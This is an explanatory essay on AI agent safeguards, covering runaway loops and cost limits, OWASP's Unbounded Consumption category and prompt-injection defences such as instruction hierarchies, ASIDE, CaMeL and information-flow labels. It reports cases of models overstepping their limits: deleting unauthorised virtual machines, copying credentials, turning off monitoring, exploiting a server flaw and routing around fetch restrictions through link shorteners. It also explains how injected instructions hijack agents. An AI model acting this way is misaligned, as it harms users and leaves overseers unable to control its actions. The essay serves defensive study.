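Reusing stored results, known as caching, makes this much cheaper. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for reused text, the long run costs $13.14, with $1.20 for 400,000 tokens of new text and $11.94 for 39.8 million reused tokens. The short run costs about 23 cents. Caching cuts the long run's bill by almost nine tenths, but the long run still costs 56 times as much as the short one.

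Many programs shorten the earlier text when it nears the limit of what the model can read at once. This keeps the text for each step from growing, but the rewritten text is billed at full price, and the model may repeat a failed attempt if the summary leaves it out.

### Limits on steps, money and time

The simplest fix is a step limit, which ends the run after a set number of rounds even if the model requests more. Default limits vary widely between frameworks for building agents. According to their 2025 documentation, the default was 10 turns for OpenAI's Agents SDK, 20 for CrewAI and 25 steps for LangChain's LangGraph. Anthropic's Agent SDK had no limit unless the developer set one. Developers can change these limits, and new versions may have different defaults.

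The limits are also in different units. A typical LangGraph agent used one step for the model and another for the tool, so 25 steps allowed about 12 rounds of tool calls. When a run reached its limit, OpenAI's kit raised an error, whereas CrewAI prompted the agent to give its best answer. Raising an error is safer if a user might mistake unfinished work for a result.

A step limit doesn't control how long a single step runs or how many resources it uses. One tool call can start five servers. In Ryan_L's log, a single call lasted 37 hours. A program that counts calls might have counted it as one step, whereas a timeout would have ended it.

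A spending cap limits cost more directly. In Anhaia's design, the program adds the price of each response to a running total and stops when the total reaches a ceiling, such as 50 cents for a customer support conversation or $5 for a research task that the user has approved. The price can be calculated only after the model has answered, so the last call can push the total over the ceiling. The total also covers only model calls, so it would not have included the DN42 servers.

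Cloud providers' budget tools do count servers, but they work too slowly to stop an agent. InfoQ reports that AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. Kelly points out that an alert, unlike an enforced cap, only notifies someone of money already spent and doesn't prevent further model calls.

AWS records a server launch within minutes, but the cost appears a day later. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, therefore recommends alerts for launches of large servers. He also suggests blocking expensive server types in any account an agent uses. The block is the stronger measure because it works even if nobody reads the alert. It would have stopped the DN42 agent from launching large servers, although the agent could still have launched many small ones.

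### Detecting repetition

Anhaia also suggests detecting loops directly. Before each tool call, the program computes a short code from the tool's name and input, and it stops the run if the same code appears twice in one conversation. This can catch a simple loop on its second round, long before a cap on steps or spending takes effect.

But the check only recognizes identical input. Anhaia says it would have caught the $47,000 loop on the second round because one agent kept asking for clarification with "effectively the same payload". If the agent had changed a single word each time, every request would have produced a new code and the check would have missed the loop.

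The check also stops useful work. A coding agent may run the same test with identical input after every change to a program. For tools that people expect an agent to call repeatedly, such as one that checks whether a job has finished, Anhaia recommends stopping at the third identical call instead of the second, but a long repair may need dozens of test runs. Comparing the results as well would help, because an agent that makes the same call and gets the same error five times is more likely to be stuck than one whose errors keep changing.

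Someone also needs to be able to stop a run. A stop button in the chat window is enough only if the user is watching, and the most expensive loops happen when nobody is. Stopping the agent may not stop what it has started, since a rented server keeps running and costing money after the program that ordered it has ended. To stop a run completely, someone also has to cancel the agent's access and shut down its servers.

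### What a step limit cannot do

A step limit guarantees that the loop ends, because ordinary software counts the steps and the model can't change the count. If the cost of each step is also limited, the total bill is limited too. But the agent is no better at judging whether it has finished. An agent that would have repeated a failed search 200 times will repeat it 20 times and then stop, with the task still undone.

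The limit also interrupts agents that are making progress. Suppose a task needs 30 steps and the limit is 20. The first run reads 420,000 tokens and produces nothing usable. If the user raises the limit and starts again, the second run reads 930,000, so the task uses 45% more tokens than it would have with no limit. The user can avoid most of this waste by saving the state of the first run and continuing from there, as long as someone can tell that the agent was progressing and not stuck.

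More capable models make it harder to choose a step limit. A chatbot that looks up an address needs two or three steps, so a limit of ten does no harm. A coding agent may need hundreds of tool calls for one request. Raising the limit from 20 to 200 to allow such work also lets a stuck agent read up to 40.2 million tokens instead of 420,000. Newer models may get stuck less often, but each failure can use far more tokens under the higher limit. Developers could help show whether newer models are better at stopping by publishing the share of runs that end at the limit and how many of those were still making progress.

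### From Model Denial of Service to Unbounded Consumption

OWASP's first list of AI risks, in 2023, called this kind of problem Model Denial of Service, after attacks that flood a service until it stops working for everyone else. A runaway agent, however, may leave the service working and harm only the person who pays for it. The 2025 list replaced the category with Unbounded Consumption. Sauter explains in *Beyond DoS* that the change acknowledged a wider range of harms, including financial losses and model theft.

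OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends 15 remedies. Several would help with a runaway agent, including timeouts, per-user quotas and a limit on the total number of actions. But the entry, renamed since 2023, added few remedies for this problem. The 2023 version had already recommended limiting total actions and mentioned Auto-GPT by name. Much of the new material, such as watermarks and limits on how much the service reveals about the model's probabilities, addresses people who copy a model by querying it. All six example scenarios in the 2025 version involve an attacker.

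The 2026 edition kept the name and changed more of the advice. Invicti reports that the edition now recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that can halt an individual agent. According to the edition, limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. For instance, a stuck agent that makes six requests a minute would pass most rate limits, even as each request becomes longer and more expensive than the last.

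The category also rose from tenth place to sixth. OWASP still focuses mostly on attackers, since it now describes the risk as letting them trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. But a spending cap limits a loop whether an attacker or a mistake caused it, so the new advice covers both, though only in products whose developers follow it.

### Agents that persist past a restriction

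An agent should sometimes stop before it has finished because it has met a restriction. For example, a user may have authorised only certain actions, or a website may require a payment. An agent that carries on anyway can do harm in very few steps, well before any step limit stops it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to take actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or turning off monitoring. OpenAI had both models continue real coding sessions begun by its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. An AI monitor then rated the final turn of each session for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, with these actions at level 3. OpenAI says the absolute rates were low and that it never saw Sol reach level 4, which requires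 a broader misaligned plan.

In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, ended the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running. When the job could not read its files, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine, which the user had not authorised.

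OpenAI attributes such behaviour to an eagerness to finish and a tendency to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase, and it saw stronger effects when the system prompt emphasised persistence. Developers want persistence because an agent that gives up at the first error is useless for long jobs, but an instruction to persist can also keep the agent from stopping when it should.

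The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But the results reflect use by OpenAI's staff, who often choose the highest reasoning settings, so customers may see different rates. Sol also improved in a related way, misrepresenting whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations.

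Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, much as forwarding addresses had got past ChatGPT's image check.

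Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations and many details, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that claim.

Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents. This protects other people's websites from Anthropic's tests, but it doesn't change how Claude behaves for customers who give it internet access. Tests without the internet may also be worse at revealing the problem, because a model may behave differently on a simulated website.

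According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also has a more selective control, a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a step limit, it can stop an agent at the first harmful step, but only if it detects that the step is harmful.

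The agent itself can't yet be relied on to do this. Anthropic had reported more serious incidents in July and September, in which Claude took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. It found that the models always kept to the exercise they had been given and in some cases tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited the record of one incident to show more clearly that it was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still went ahead.

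## Whether models can be made to separate instructions from data

A step limit stops an agent no matter how badly its model behaves. An equally reliable fix for prompt injection would prevent a model from ever treating outside text as an instruction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone can build such a fix into a language model.

In the centre's December 2025 post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C argues that prompt injection has no remedy equivalent to the parameterised query. A parameterised query enforces a distinction databases already make between commands, which they execute, and data, which they store or compare. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing inside it marks any of that text as data. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program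 that someone with few privileges can trick into using its own greater privileges.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and called it "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". OpenAI offered less argument, saying only that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Both statements are predictions, and David C's is also hedged, giving only "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate the flaw.

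### What models know about their input

A model only predicts the next token, but it could in principle predict different tokens depending on whether a sentence was marked as data. Next-token prediction describes the model's output and leaves open what the model computes to produce it.

Ordinary models contain some information about which text is instructions and which is data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal values of several models. The classifiers could tell instructions from data fairly reliably, but only after several layers of processing, because the model has to work out the difference from context. The model often gets this wrong. In one version of Llama 3.1, an internal pattern associated with instructions was active on 12% of the data tokens, and on 39% of the tokens in instructions that the researchers had planted in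 the data.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) identifies two shortcuts that models use to tell a developer's text from a user's: the type of task and how close the text is to the beginning of the input. A model that has only learned that real instructions come first may pass a test that always puts them first.

So David C is right that models have no reliable mark separating data from instructions, but the claim that nothing marks text as data is too strong if it means that models have no trace of the difference.

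### Training models to rank instructions

Training is one way to make models better at separating instructions from data. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed that OpenAI's models rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user, then the results of tool calls. A model would follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones.

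The researchers made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

Ranking instructions resolves conflicts between them, but an injected instruction doesn't have to conflict with any other. The newsletter in the inbox example could contain an instruction to mention the shop's sale first, which contradicts neither the developer nor the user. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by training the model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing or using tools. That is safer, but it makes the model less useful when a user wants it to follow the steps on a web page.

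The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust against attacks, and up to 34% more robust against kinds it had not been trained on. The model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

In *IH-Challenge*, a later paper from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) applied such training to GPT-5 Mini, using an attacker model that kept adjusting its messages to the current version of GPT-5 Mini. They used simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program could grade the answers. The training raised the share of attacks that the model resisted in OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injection from 44% to 100%.

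Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the trained model and other versions, and let them refine their attempts. The attackers broke the trained model on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original. Their tasks were simple conflicts like the PIN task, while the fixed test used agents that could send email, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a perfect score on one test did not mean that the model would always respect the ranking.

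Training makes the right response more likely on texts that resemble the examples, but nothing in the software rules out the wrong response on other texts. A programmer can confirm that a query is parameterised by checking the code, but testing can't confirm that a trained model always responds correctly unless it covers every possible text. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, published in October 2026, offers a new way to generate training examples, by running two text-processing instructions as Python programs. Better examples may make the right response more likely, but they won't guarantee it.

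### Building a mark into the model

Zverev and colleagues propose a method, ASIDE, that marks data to help a model distinguish it from instructions. An email program can separate the user's text from the text of a message, but an ordinary model loses this distinction because a given token has the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) wherever it comes from. For data, ASIDE splits these numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The software applies the rotation according to the source of the text, so an attacker can't avoid it by choosing different words.

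Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six small open models and trained them on ordinary examples, without any attacks. The models became much better at ignoring instructions in the data, and were about as useful as before. On average, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The rotation itself seems to be responsible, because when the researchers gave planted instructions the embeddings of real ones, the model followed them almost twice as often.

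David C's premise is therefore true of ordinary models but not of every model someone could build. Yet marking the data didn't solve the problem. A classifier could identify the data perfectly from the first layer of an ASIDE model, but the model still followed some of the instructions in that data. The tests also covered only single exchanges with prepared attacks, so they don't show how an agent would do over a hundred steps against an attacker who adapts.

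Fine-tuning a model to separate instructions from data also has a practical obstacle. *ResumeShield* (2026), which studies injection in job application screening, notes that this approach requires being able to train the model. A company that rents a model from a provider usually has to wait for the provider to fine-tune it.

### An attempt at a proof

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the doubts into a theorem. It covers models that put trusted and untrusted text through the same internal computation. The proof has three parts:

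- **Telling the source.** If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from their internal representations is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of representation are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time.
- **Reaching the controls.** Untrusted text feeds into the same internal values from which the model produces its tool calls.
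- **Covering every case.** There are infinitely many ways to encode the same message, and a finite amount of training can't guarantee the right behaviour on all of them.

The argument about infinitely many encodings is the most convincing, and it matches what Guo and colleagues saw. The argument about telling where text comes from matters less than it seems. Pant and colleagues assume but do not prove that the representations overlap deeper inside the model. ASIDE also suggests that a model can be fooled even when the source is perfectly clear.

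The theorem also concerns a rule under which decisions about tools may depend on what an untrusted text means but not on how it is encoded. A model that obeyed every injected instruction, in any encoding, would satisfy this rule but be useless as a defence.

More importantly, Pant and colleagues exclude several designs from the theorem, including models that handle trusted and untrusted text in separate parts with a narrow connection between them, and systems in which software outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. The proof therefore supports the NCSC's view of today's models but doesn't rule out a remedy that uses one of these designs. David C doesn't rule out a remedy either, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

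### CaMeL and one email

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. They assumed that any model reading outside text can be fooled. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a harmless task in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

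1. A first model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program, which fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. CaMeL's own software runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from outside.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and looks for the address. The software accepts only an email address as the answer.
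4. The software records that this address came from the email and is therefore untrusted too.
5. Before sending, the software checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the software can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction may fool the second model, but that model can't call any tools. The first model never receives the instruction, so the program's steps stay the same. At worst, the second model returns the stranger's address, and the policy check catches it.

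That check is CaMeL's main improvement on an earlier design. In 2023 Willison proposed a similar pair of models, one with tools and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that in his design an attacker could still change the address and receive whatever the user was sending to Bob. CaMeL prevents this by tracking where each value came from.

CaMeL works much like a parameterised query. It fixes the structure of the task before any outside text arrives, then inserts that text only as a value. But a false value can do more harm in an email than in a database search, where a false surname only finds the wrong customer. A false email address can send a contract to the wrong person, so CaMeL also needs policies about values.

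Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark for injection attacks on agents, and provides strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. They also say that prompt injection is not fully solved. CaMeL can't freely complete tasks whose steps depend on what a message says. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the landlord's note requests, the first model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the note.

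### Rules about which powers to combine

CaMeL requires a developer to rebuild the agent. A simpler approach is to limit which powers an agent has at the same time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents this. Willison addressed the rule mainly to users, because someone who connects tools from several companies can combine all three without any of the companies knowing.

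Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to other kinds of harm. It says that within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

The two rules differ for an inbox assistant that can delete messages but can't send anything. It doesn't have the lethal trifecta, because the data can't get out. Meta's rule still requires supervision, because a malicious newsletter could make the assistant delete a draft contract.

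To follow Meta's rule, an assistant that can send mail could read only messages from trusted senders. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft. Or it could work without any private data. That would defeat the purpose of most inbox assistants but may suit an assistant that researches the web.

Meta says an injection would have no meaningful impact on an agent without sensitive access. This seems too optimistic, since an agent that reads web pages and fills in forms could still submit false information. The limit to one session also helps only if nothing carries over to the next, and injected instructions have survived in ChatGPT's memory from one conversation to another.

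David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After opening the shop's newsletter, the assistant could do only what the shop can do, so it couldn't send mail from the user's account.

### The objections and the replies

These designs all make agents less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers who designed their patterns to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks and consider this a worthwhile trade. It probably is for a bank's support assistant, which does a few known jobs, but it is harder to accept for a browser agent, which people use because it can do almost anything.

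The reply is that restrictions need to apply only when a dangerous combination arises. Microsoft's FIDES system labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before each tool call. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies FIDES to the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The stranger's issue is untrusted and the other repository is private, so an agent that has read both can't post in public. An agent that works only on public repositories can continue uninterrupted.

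The labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. Suppose Alex's agent has read an email containing Priya's sales figures, which only Alex and Priya may see, and another email that only Alex and Marco may see. A reply based on both emails may go only to people allowed to see both, and Alex is the only one. The agent therefore can't send Priya's figures to Marco by mistake.

But labels can restrict too much. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), once an agent has read one untrusted issue, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the issue from the text. An agent that reads outside content all day would soon face this restriction.

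Someone also has to write the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's limitations, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do it. Microsoft's software for connecting other companies' MCP servers to its label system requires, for every tool, a description of the output, a function that passes on the labels and a policy. Companies can reduce the work by supplying defaults, such as always allowing tools that only read from a closed source and always asking the user about destructive ones. A tool's makers could also write one policy for everyone, but users would then have to trust the makers' judgement.

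When a policy blocks an action, the software usually asks the user whether to allow it, and people who see too many requests start approving them all. Expertise doesn't fully prevent such lapses. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Microsoft replies that labels make requests rarer and more informative, because the software asks only when something is at stake and can name the people who would newly see the data. This is plausible, and Microsoft says its earlier research showed that labels can reduce the need for human intervention.

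The hardest objection is that hostile data can do harm through permitted actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would probably not be enough, because hostile data can still corrupt the input to a tool. In the CaMeL example, the email might give an outdated address for Bob that is still among the user's trusted contacts. The policy would then allow the reminder to go to the wrong address. It would also allow a false summary.

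No policy on tool calls can fully solve this problem, because the software would have to know which facts are true. The reply is that the damage is limited, since a misdirected reminder does much less harm than a stolen inbox. CaMeL can eliminate some consequences of injection, such as an email adding a new step to the plan, but it only contains the rest.

### Where the designs are in use

By the end of 2026, parts of these designs had reached products, mostly as options. In May, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. The feature is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. If they forget to label a tool's output, the software treats it as trusted and public, which can reopen the flaw. Microsoft has asked developers whether this default should be stricter.

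GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results on request. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, can check them, but only when an experimental setting is turned on and only for selected tools from GitHub's server. The labels are also fairly crude. Everything from a private repository counts as trusted, so if an employee pasted a stranger's bug report into one, any instructions in the report would be trusted too.

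Some vendors already limit an agent's powers in simpler ways. The logged-out mode in ChatGPT Atlas, for example, fits Meta's rule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid credential does not determine which actions an agent is authorised to take. The GitHub attack exploited this gap between access and authorisation.

AI detection of attacks has come into wider everyday use. For example, Willison notes that Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026. Auto mode interrupts users less than constant approval requests do and doesn't require them to supply policies. But Willison has long argued that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

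### The comparison with deceived employees

OpenAI's comparison with scams suggests a more relaxed view, that people should not demand a guarantee from an agent that they would not demand from a person. Companies have never made their staff immune to fraud, but they still let staff read email and spend money. They manage the risk with spending limits, second signatures and training. OpenAI hopes that people will eventually trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

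The comparison with employees supports limiting what an agent may do, since a new employee doesn't get access to everything either. It is a weaker argument for accepting the remaining risk. Because every copy of a model is the same, an attack that works on one will often work on thousands, whereas a letter that fools one employee may not fool the next. An attacker can also practise on a model in private for as long as they like, but an employee who received 200 versions of the same fraudulent letter would probably report them.

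A deceived employee usually remembers the experience, but a model doesn't learn from a successful attack unless its developer finds out and retrains it. However, the developer can then update every copy at once.

The comparison is also too pessimistic in one respect. With software, a company can come much closer than it can with an employee to ensuring that nothing in a letter affects what happens after it is read. It can have one model plan the work without seeing the letter and another read the letter without being able to act.
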